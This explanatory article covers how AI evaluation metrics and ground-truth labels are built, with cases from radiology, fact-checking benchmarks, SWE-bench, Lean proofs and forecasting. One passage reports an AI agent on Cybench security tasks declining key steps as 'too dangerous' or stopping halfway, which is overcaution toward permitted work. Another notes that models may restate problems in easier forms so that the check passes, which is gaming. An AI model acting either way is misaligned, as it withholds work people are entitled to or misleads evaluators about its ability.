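# Objective and subjective metrics in AI evaluation, and how ground truth is established

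## What makes a metric objective or subjective

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, by giving it tasks and scoring its outputs. Some scores depend on facts about the world, such as whether a program runs or a forecast came true, while others depend on someone's opinion of the output. These are usually called "objective" and "subjective" scores, but both words blur the distinction between what makes an answer right and how anyone checks an answer against that standard.

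In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks an AI model why the boiler keeps losing pressure. The model replies that the expansion vessel, a small tank that absorbs the swelling of heated water, has lost its air charge and needs pumping up. Three evaluators score the answer. The first uses a program that awards a point only for the exact words in its answer key, "faulty expansion vessel". The model worded its answer differently, so it scores 0. The second shows ten readers the answer beside a rival model's reply, which is longer and friendlier and blames a valve. Four of the ten prefer the expansion-vessel answer, so it scores 0.4. The third waits to see whether the repair works, and scores the answer 1 after the homeowner pumps up the vessel and the pressure holds for a month.

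Each of these procedures is a metric, a way of turning outputs into a number. All three evaluators presumably wanted to measure the model's skill at diagnosing household faults. That skill is the construct, the quality a test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before they run any tests, because the definition limits what they can later claim.

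Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and identified the construct, task and metric in each. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the recorded answer. Of these three, only the metric is mechanical. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Experts can therefore disagree about what a benchmark measures even when a program scores it without error.

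### Where "ground truth" comes from

Ground truth is the set of values that evaluators treat as correct when they score outputs. The value recorded for a single item is its reference label, and the full set of reference labels is the answer key. In the boiler case, "faulty expansion vessel" is a reference label.

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces the phrase "ground truth" to a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth, and finds the technical sense in CIA reports on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. An aircraft's sensors recorded a site from above, and people at the site documented what was there. In one report, the ground truth included hourly weather for the previous day, photographs of the targets and an analysis of all exposed materials. The term had appeared in print in remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft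 and satellites, by 1965. According to Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* illustrates the later sense, a trusted set of data used to calibrate an algorithm, with a 1977 text that treats an original image as the ground truth.

In remote sensing, "ground truth" meant data that somebody had gone and collected by looking. In machine learning, it refers to the expected outputs, "obtained by any means" (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020, *Ground truth to fake geographies*). The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is just as permissive. It defines ground truth as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data", and a note adds that this value need not consistently match the real-world one.

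A ground-truth label can differ from the fact it is meant to record. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous, based on a field guide. The dataset's creators labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous", and no record survives of which ones these were. This caution is sensible for deciding what to eat, but a model that correctly identifies one of these mushrooms as edible is marked wrong.

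Woodhouse would like his field to give up the term "ground truth", since it refers only to an accepted reference value, usually the best measurement available. He quotes a 1972 paper in which the remote-sensing researcher Roger Hoffer reported that the term had already "fallen into disfavor", partly because errors in data collection had sometimes made the "truth" false.

### Truth source and scoring step

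"Objective" is also used loosely, and this predates AI. In language teaching, TeachingEnglish's *Objective test* defines an objective test as one that has right or wrong answers "and so can be marked objectively". This definition links the truth source and the scoring step, which can vary independently. The truth source is whatever makes the reference value right, either a fact about the world or somebody's judgement. The scoring step compares an output with the reference, either by a fixed rule or through a judge who reads the output.

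The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats faithfulness to facts and freedom from personal bias as different conceptions of objectivity. It also mentions in passing that one could settle every disagreement by the rule that the person of higher social rank is always right. Anyone could apply that rule without personal bias, but it would have nothing to do with the facts.

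A metric is objective if its truth source is a fact that doesn't depend on what the raters (the people who label or grade items) think. It is subjective if its truth source is the judgement of one or more raters. The scoring step is a separate choice, so there are four combinations.

| | A fixed rule scores the output | A judge scores the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The truth source is a fact** | A test suite runs on submitted code | An expert reads a mathematical proof |
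| **The truth source is a judgement** | A program looks for an exact match with a crowd's majority label | A reader votes for the better of two answers |

In the everyday senses of the words, test suites are objective and preference votes are subjective. A test suite is a set of small programs that call the submitted code and compare its output with the correct output. Whether a function returns 12 is a fact, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although someone did choose the tests, and that choice matters a good deal for what a pass is worth. In a preference vote, readers choose the answer they like better, and that preference is itself the standard. Readers may be wrong about which answer is more accurate, but there is nothing further to check their preference against.

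The expert reading a proof is a less obvious case, because her verdict is a judgement and she may miss a gap. But the proof is valid or invalid whoever reads it, so when two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Mathematicians can also translate the proof into a formal language and run a proof checker, a program that verifies every step by rule. This changes the scoring step but not the truth source. Scoring by rule is not always more accurate than scoring by judgement. In the boiler case, the exact-match program withheld the point, but a judge comparing the answer with the key would have seen that both named the same part and awarded it.

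Exact match with a crowd's label is a subjective metric, because the label depends on the raters' judgment. People mistake it for an objective one because a program does the scoring and two laboratories that run it on the same outputs will get the same number. GoEmotions, a dataset from 2020, consists of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with 28 emotion categories. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, looked up what its five raters had chosen. One picked excitement and joy, another picked approval and relief, and the other three picked admiration, gratitude, and approval and desire, respectively. The dataset keeps any label that at least two raters picked, so the comment's official emotion is approval, which three of the five raters had not chosen.

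Kucharski then compared each rater with the consensus labels and found that most matched them poorly. A language model that the dataset's makers had trained on those labels scored 0.46, where 1 is perfect, which was better than 87% of the raters. Kucharski's explanation is that the model had learned, at best, the makers' rule for combining votes. Neither the model nor the raters could tell what the commenter actually felt, so the model's higher score is not good evidence that it understands emotion better than most people do.

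It is often unclear from a benchmark's published description which combination it uses. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching, and 40.7% used no other metric. Model judges, AI models that grade the outputs of AI models, appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and model judges have probably become more common since. These figures describe only the scoring step, so the 81.3% includes both exact matches with the answer to an arithmetic problem and exact matches with a vote about emotions. The term "automated" is also too broad to show which combination is used. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science applies it to any scoring without direct human judgement of individual items, including scoring by model judges and test suites.

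Even the subject matter of a test does not settle its truth source. When developers label medical images for a radiology model, the labels sometimes come from pathology or laboratory results and sometimes from the opinion of experienced radiologists, as Moore and Toumpanakis, in *Ground truth*, explain. There is a fact about whether the patient has a tumour either way. But where the radiologists' opinion is the last word, a model that spots a tumour they all missed gets marked down for it. Suppose one model agrees with 90% of biopsy results and another with 90% of radiologists' readings. A table of results would show the same figure for both, and only the first figure is a rate of being right about tumours. (Högberg and colleagues would add that even an instrument's readings depend on human choices, and that every ground truth is in that sense constructed.)

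### Reliability and validity

An objective metric can still be a bad one. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure. A simple model from measurement theory shows how the two differ. Write an observed score as

X = T + b + e

where T is the system's true standing on the construct, b is a systematic error that recurs every time, and e is a random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average of n repeated scores has a random error of σ/√n. A hundred repeats cut the noise to a tenth. They do nothing to b. The measurement standard ISO 5725, which Woodhouse discusses, divides accuracy along similar lines into trueness (the bias) and precision (the scatter). The parallel is loose, because trueness presupposes a true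 or at least an accepted value to compare with, and nobody has one for "reasoning".

A repeatable score can still be misleading. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent ten times on each of the 40 professional-level security challenges in Cybench. An attempt succeeds only if the agent finds a hidden string called a flag. The results were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read a sample of the low-scoring attempts, they found several in which the agent had declined a key step, often describing it as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. They concluded that refusals were probably affecting the results. An agent that refuses consistently will get much the same low score on every rerun, so more runs would only have made the researchers more confident in a score that understated its skill. The error also varies between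 systems, so a cautious model will rank below a compliant one of equal ability.

The standard example of a valid but noisy measure comes from the statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 on a livestock competition in which hundreds of people had guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Each guess was an estimate of the right quantity but an unreliable one, and averaging produced a reliable estimate because the errors largely cancelled. Kucharski contrasts this with GoEmotions. The ox could be weighed afterwards, but there is no equivalent measurement for the emotion in a Reddit comment, so averaging more votes gives a steadier estimate of what raters think without showing that they are right.

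Validity also depends on the claim a score is used to support. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows its categories from psychological testing, asks evaluators to state the claim and decide whether its object is a criterion, roughly an outcome one can measure directly, or a construct. A high score on GSM8K is good evidence that a model can answer grade-school word problems like those in the set, but the claim that it can reason in several steps needs further argument. Likewise, the Cybench scores might be a fair measure of how often that agent, in that setup, completes security tasks, even if they are a poor measure of how many it could complete.

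It can be rational to choose a subjective metric even when an objective one is available, because the subjective one may be more valid. An examiner's opinion of a letter of complaint takes more work to obtain than a set of true-or-false answers, but TeachingEnglish's *Subjective test* acknowledges that tests of this kind "can be more valid" because the learner has to write a whole text for a particular reader, which is what writing ability is. The international network warns of the same trade-off in AI. Evaluators who decide to automate grading come under pressure to test whatever a machine can score easily, and may end up measuring a proxy for what they cared about. Only 53.4% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

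Evaluators who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what a score should be based on. Some want to use outcomes and mechanical checks wherever possible. Others treat human judgement as the standard, and still others deny that a single ground truth exists. A more practical position is to use model judges and correct them against a gold set, a small set of items with trusted labels. Much of the disagreement is about five questions: how often the reference answers are wrong, whether passing a mechanical check means the work is good, whether people's judgements match the facts, whether disagreement between raters is error or information, and how to score work that nobody can yet check.

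## How a ground truth is made

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a health chatbot gives good advice. "Good advice" is too vague to label, since it could mean accurate, kind, or clear advice. The developer might narrow it to whether the chatbot sends people to hospital when they need to go and reassures them when they don't. Each test item is then a patient's message, and each reference label is "urgent" or "not urgent".

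The developer now has to choose a source of truth from at least five candidates. A measurement, such as a blood test for heart damage, gives a direct answer, but only for patients who had the test. A later outcome, such as whether a hospital admitted the patient within a week, takes time to arrive and can be misleading. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, point out that when a patient never returns, a clinic may conclude that its diagnosis was right, although the patient may have got worse and gone elsewhere. An expert can label any message, but charges for the work and may be wrong. A crowd of lay raters costs less and can sensibly judge whether an answer is easy to understand, but is a poor judge of whether chest pain is urgent. Finally, the developer can write the messages and so know the answers in advance, for example by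 describing a textbook heart attack in a message meant to be urgent. Such synthetic messages may be unrealistic, because real patients rarely describe textbook heart attacks.

A test can mislead even if every label is right, because its items may be the wrong mix. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the US. Questions about self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.7%, so a chatbot could mishandle every one of them and lose less than a point on a pooled score out of 100. The comparison with office visits is imperfect because people may well ask chatbots and doctors different things. The researchers didn't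 test whether models do worse on the rare topics, but they argue that the benchmarks offer hardly any evidence either way.

Next, the developer writes guidelines that tell raters what each label means and how to treat difficult cases. For example, if the guidelines don't say whether chest pain that stopped an hour ago is urgent, two doctors who would do the same thing in a clinic may label a message about it differently. Several raters then label the same items without seeing one another's answers. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe the usual routine. Two or more raters label a sample, and the team measures how often they agree and revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough. After that, a single rater labels each remaining item. Teams seldom ask whether the sample resembled the rest of the data, so the agreement figure may not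 hold for the rest.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. The trouble is that raters can agree a lot by luck. Suppose raters A and B each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as pass or fail:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 80 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers. But A passes 90 of the 100 and B passes 85. If each had handed out labels at random at those rates, both would pass an answer 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time, and both would fail it 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. Chance alone would produce 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining 22 points the raters achieved:

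κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two raters agree so often mainly because both pass nearly every answer. Both failed only five of the 20 answers that at least one of them failed.

An agreement score of 0.32 counts as "fair" on a popular scale from 1977, but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that researchers don't all accept such cut-offs. James also urges researchers to report confidence intervals. For these 100 answers, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.58, so the underlying agreement could be anywhere from close to chance to reasonably good.

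Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently agree on 82% of items (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If half the items deserve a pass, their kappa is 0.64. If 95% do, it drops to 0.25, even though the raters are just as accurate. Lopsided labels are common in safety testing, where a model may refuse nearly every request in a category. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a comparison of AI models as safety raters, reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures.

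Krippendorff's alpha covers cases that Cohen's kappa does not. Kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. Alpha accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With pass or fail labels, every disagreement counts as 1. On a five-point scale, the evaluator can use the squared distance between two ratings, so 4 against 5 counts as 1 and 1 against 5 counts as 16. Alpha also estimates chance from everyone's labels pooled together, while kappa uses each rater's own rates. On the 100 answers above, the two are almost the same, at about 0.32. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model to a pool of human raters and uses alpha to check whether the mixed group agrees as well as the people do among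 themselves.

None of these figures measures accuracy. As Passonneau and Carpenter observe, two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

### Combining the labels

An answer key normally needs one label per item, so the developer has to combine several raters' labels into one, which some researchers think is a mistake. The simplest method is a majority vote, which treats all raters as equally good. Another is adjudication, in which experts discuss the disputed items or a senior expert rules on them. Adjudication makes sense when one rater may have noticed something the others missed, because the experts can choose a minority label if there is a good argument for it. However, it takes expert time, and in a discussion the most senior person may prevail because of rank.

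A third way is to give more weight to the more accurate raters. The developer can estimate the raters' accuracy and the right labels together, even though each depends on the other. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using patient records for which nobody had the true answers. Their method starts from provisional labels, such as majority votes, and estimates each rater's error rates from them. It then uses those error rates to work out how probable each label is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

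Suppose three raters, A, B and C, each mark the same 20 answers as pass or fail. All three agree on ten answers. C disagrees with the other two on five, B on three and A on two. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that passes and fails are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on passes as on fails.

The first round takes the majority to be right everywhere. That makes A right on 18 of the 20 answers (90%), B on 17 (85%) and C on 15 (75%). Now consider one of the two answers on which A stands alone. The chance of A being wrong while B and C are right is 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.064. The chance of A being right while B and C are wrong is 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.034. The majority label therefore has a probability of 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.034), or about 65%. In the second round, the method recalculates everyone's accuracy, this time counting that majority label as 65% right instead of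 certainly right, and so on:

| Round | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | C's accuracy | Probability that B and C are right when A disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| 2 | 89% | 82% | 70% | 57% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% | 69% | 54% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 68% | 49% |
| Settled | 93% | 79% | 67% | 36% |

The method gives A's label rather than the majority's because A agrees with B on 15 answers and with C on 13, while B and C agree on only 12. One would expect this pattern if A were the best of the three. But twenty answers are far too few to rely on, and 64% is low confidence in A's label.

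The full model estimates separate error rates for each true label, so it can allow for a rater who hardly ever fails anything. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters choose category 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 11% because the category is rare and those two raters often choose it by mistake. Passonneau and Carpenter also used the model on a real task, identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It produced confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

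The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. If B and C learned from the same faulty textbook and always give the same label, the model will estimate that both are always right and count every disagreement with them as an error by A. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a milder case, in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. Adding more raters with the same training doesn't fix this, so the developer needs evidence from outside the group.

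### Biopsies and panels of radiologists

Medicine sometimes has evidence against which to check an expert's judgment. For breast cancer, doctors check a radiologist's reading against biopsy results or the patient's health over the following years. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites research showing that radiologists in the US miss up to 12% of breast cancers at the first mammogram, so an answer key built from those readings would contain the same misses.

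Developers often use radiologists' opinions anyway, for reasons Lebovitz and colleagues give in their 2023 article. Most patients never have a biopsy, and biopsying every patient in a dataset would be extremely expensive. (Biopsy labels also cover a skewed sample, because the patients who have one are mostly those whose scans already looked suspicious.) The diagnosis in a patient's record is cheap to obtain. A panel of experts costs more, but it can label any image the developer chooses.

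The three researchers behind the 2021 study spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while it decided whether to adopt five AI tools. For most of the tools, developers reported accuracy as an AUC, which is 1 if a tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. The department's managers, who were radiologists themselves, then ran pilots comparing the tools' results with labels from their own staff.

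| Tool | Source of the developer's labels | Developer's score | Source of the hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | One of four experts, with corrections by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 (overlap with the experts' outlines) | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
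| Mammogram reading | Biopsies within 120 days | 0.93 | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist, with pathology where available |
| Chest X-ray triage | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. One manager said of an outline that was supposed to show a tumour, "It takes half the scalp with it." When the managers tried to find out why, they learned that the radiologists in the mammography tool's original test had not looked at patients' earlier images, which would count as malpractice in the clinic.

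The managers then examined their own labels, which were not much better. Neuroradiologists have several standards for outlining a tumour, which give different results. When the managers displayed one of the department's outlines, they argued at length about whether it was any good. A manager on the bone-age pilot admitted to having no idea how good the department's experts were at the task. For the chest tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed the ground truth although the patients' conditions were the same.

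The pilots are weaker evidence against the two breast tools than they seem. The tools' original scores came from comparisons with biopsies or a year's follow-up, but the hospital compared them mostly with one radiologist's opinion. Where the tool and the radiologist disagreed and there was no biopsy, the pilot couldn't show which was right. The managers saw this problem and left the future of both tools open. They took the other three further for reasons other than proven accuracy. The existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that one manager thought almost anything would be an improvement, and some false alarms are tolerable in a chest tool that only reorders the queue.

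The 2021 study lists the mammography tool's labels as biopsies, but the 2023 article describes a mammography tool from the same fieldwork whose labels came from radiologists judging a single image. Perhaps the radiologists were the tool's human competitors in the test rather than the source of its labels. A score of 0.93 would measure how well the tool matches biopsy results in the first case and radiologists' judgments in the second. Lebovitz and colleagues advise buyers to ask how the profession itself checks such decisions and compare the developer's labels with that standard.

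### Ground truth as a repeated audit

For some tasks, experts produce poor labels and there is no independent test, such as a biopsy, to correct them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *DeepFact* with AI-written research reports. These reports draw on many scientific sources and can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single claim can take hours. The researchers wanted a benchmark for automatic fact-checkers in which each claim is labeled as supported by the literature, contradicted by it, or inconclusive.

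The team recruited doctoral students who had published in the relevant fields and let them pick the reports they felt most confident checking. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Most were real sentences with a planted error, and the rest were claims the researchers had verified as correct. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right.

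Adding a second expert would not have been an easy fix. In an earlier trial, second annotators often deferred to the first when their specialties differed even slightly, which raised agreement without improving the labels. The same lack of independence makes the Dawid-Skene model's estimates misleading.

The team therefore stopped treating the first labels as final. In their procedure, Audit-then-Score, an AI fact-checker goes through the benchmark and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with a label. An auditor, in this case the expert, compares that evidence with the recorded reasons for the label and changes the label if the fact-checker has the better case. The fact-checker receives its score only after this audit. Over three rounds, with stronger fact-checkers each time, the labels' accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Amazon Science's *Ground truth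 is a process, not a dataset*, the team's own account for a general audience, offers a plausible reason for the improvement. An expert who labels from scratch has to find the evidence as well as judge it, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

The improvement is large, but the percentages are easy to misread because 120 of the 143 hidden tests in the main test set contained planted errors. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The 60.8% mostly reflects how often experts overlook a planted error, and may differ from their accuracy on ordinary claims.

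The procedure also misses any wrong label that the fact-checker doesn't dispute, because only disputed labels are audited. In the first round of auditing, the expert and the fact-checker were both wrong on 11.2% of the hidden tests, and the experts corrected none of these. The experts did much better when the two disagreed, adopting a correct answer from the fact-checker on 22.4% of the hidden tests and giving up a correct answer of their own on only 2.8%.

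Circularity is a further worry, because the challenger in the last two rounds was DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checker, and experts chose some labels because they found its arguments convincing. DeepFact-Eval then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best rival, and some of that lead may come from its influence on the labels. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the tendencies of the systems involved. They plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

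Auditing took less expert time than the original labelling. The benchmark has 944 claims and took more than 400 expert-hours. Experts first labelled all 621 claims in the test set, but had to review only 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits, which together took about a third of the experts' time. Because the answer key can be revised, a model's score can change when the model has not, so the team ties every result to a particular version of the benchmark.

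### What to record

The version number is one of many things a reader needs to interpret a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a framework for what should be reported with a result. Its five categories follow the stages of an evaluation. The right-hand column below applies them to the ground truth.

| Category | What the framework covers | What to record about the ground truth |
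|---|---|---|
| Design | Goals, constructs, validity, development of items | The construct, the truth source, and how the developer chose the items |
| Before execution | Scoring and its validation, data splits, pilots, contamination | The guidelines, who the raters were, what information they saw, how far they agreed, and how the developer combined their labels |
| Execution | Run logs, settings, changes between runs | The version of the answer key and the method of comparing outputs with it |
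| Lifecycle | Access to the data, later use, maintenance | Each rater's original labels, and every later correction with its date and reason |
| Reporting and publication | Transparency, replication | Who produced the labels and the score, and the known weaknesses of both |

Reuel and colleagues also built a public database on this framework, with about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. The database lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. When several organisations had reported one, their scores could differ a good deal. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

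The typical benchmark had entries for only three of the 28 fields (10.7%). Developers probably document more than this, because the database had a matching documentation record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a record were 93% complete and the others 11%, so some of the missing information may be in papers that the database doesn't include. Reuel and colleagues also warn that a complete card is not evidence of a rigorous evaluation. A developer can fill in every field for a benchmark with a badly made answer key, although a reader who learns that the labels came from one radiologist can at least give the score less weight.

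## The case for scoring against outcomes and mechanical checks

The hospital managers who tried out the five radiology tools spent much of their time arguing about their own labels. A biopsy for every patient would have settled most of the argument about the two breast tools. Some people think AI evaluation should, wherever possible, score systems against facts that neither the evaluators' hopes nor the system's fluency can change, such as whether a program runs or whether a storm turns north. Someone who has spent a year building a model wants it to do well, and a fluent, confident answer makes it easy to believe that it has.

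Another laboratory can also repeat such scores without finding raters who share the first laboratory's taste. Once a mechanical check exists, each run needs little more than computer time. Outcomes can be used to score work that is better than the graders could produce, which is perhaps the best argument for them as models improve. For example, a club chess player can see which of two grandmasters won a game even if she can't tell whose moves were stronger.

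### Test suites

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned real bug reports into a test of whether a model can repair a large program. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

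For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model doesn't see the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of them:

| | Before the human fix | After the human fix | What the model's patch must do |
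|---|---|---|---|
| **Fail-to-pass tests** | Fail | Pass | Make them pass |
| **Regression tests** | Pass | Pass | Keep them passing |

One of the tasks concerns a bug in the web framework Django, which accepted usernames that ended in a line break. A natural fail-to-pass test checks that Django rejects such a username. A patch that rejected every username would pass that test but fail any regression test checking that Django accepts an ordinary username.

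The model resolves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. Each task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the program still works. The grader never compares the patch with the human fix, so the model can get credit for a solution the original programmer didn't think of. This is a clear advantage over exact match, which scored the boiler answer as wrong because of its wording.

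In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened, was 80.9%. The subset is probably easier, but that can't explain most of a rise this large. OpenAI stopped reporting the score that month, partly because an audit had found many tests that reject correct solutions.

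Tasks of this kind are now cheap to make as well as to run. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes a pipeline of AI agents that sets up the software for each task and reads the result from the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. The pipeline produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average of $0.045 each, and the exit codes matched manual inspection in every case. The paper also found that some tests meet the fail-to-pass rule only because they cannot run before the fix, for example because they call a function that the fix will create. A model that solves the problem without creating that function fails the test, so *SWE-Factory* advises against using such issues in benchmarks.

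### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof covers every possible input, including those a test suite leaves out. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, how long it is, or whether anyone understands it. To use Lean as a metric, an evaluator gives a model a set of formal statements and counts how many it proves. The evaluator also has to confirm that the proofs add no axioms of their own and don't contain "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

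The kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants to state that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, which is a famously hard problem. She could correctly write that for every number N, there is a number p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If she leaves out "greater than N", the statement is still grammatical but becomes trivial, and a model can give a valid one-line proof by choosing p = 3 every time.

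Lean's conventions can cause subtler errors. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a statement that is true of ordinary subtraction may be false in Lean, or vice versa. Someone therefore has to check the statement and the definitions it depends on. This takes judgement, but usually much less than checking the proof would, because a statement may be a few lines long and its proof thousands. The makers of a benchmark can do this once for all the models they test. The risk is greater when a model translates the problem into Lean itself, since it may produce a version easier to prove than the original.

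### Forecasts scored after the event

When a forecaster predicts next month's events, nobody has an answer key, so there is nothing for the forecaster to have memorised. The evaluator waits and then scores the forecast against what happened. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For n questions it is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

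where f is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and eight of the events happen. The first gives every event an 80% chance, so she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each of the eight and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.16. The second is certain that all ten events will happen, so he scores 0 eight times and 1 twice, for an average of 0.20. The third says 50% every time and averages 0.25. The second forecaster was wrong no more often than the first, but he scored worse because he was overconfident.

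Exaggeration never helps on average. If an event's true chance is p, the expected score for a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is smallest when f = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. Someone who wrongly gives every such rare event a 10% chance expects a score of about 0.026, far better than the 0.25 expected by a perfect forecaster of coin tosses. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same point about questions such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and concludes that one can only compare forecasters with each other.

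The forecasting platform Metaculus does this in a series of contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. It uses relative scores instead of the Brier score. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. The organisers combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one, did the same for ten leading bots, and compared the two teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

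| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

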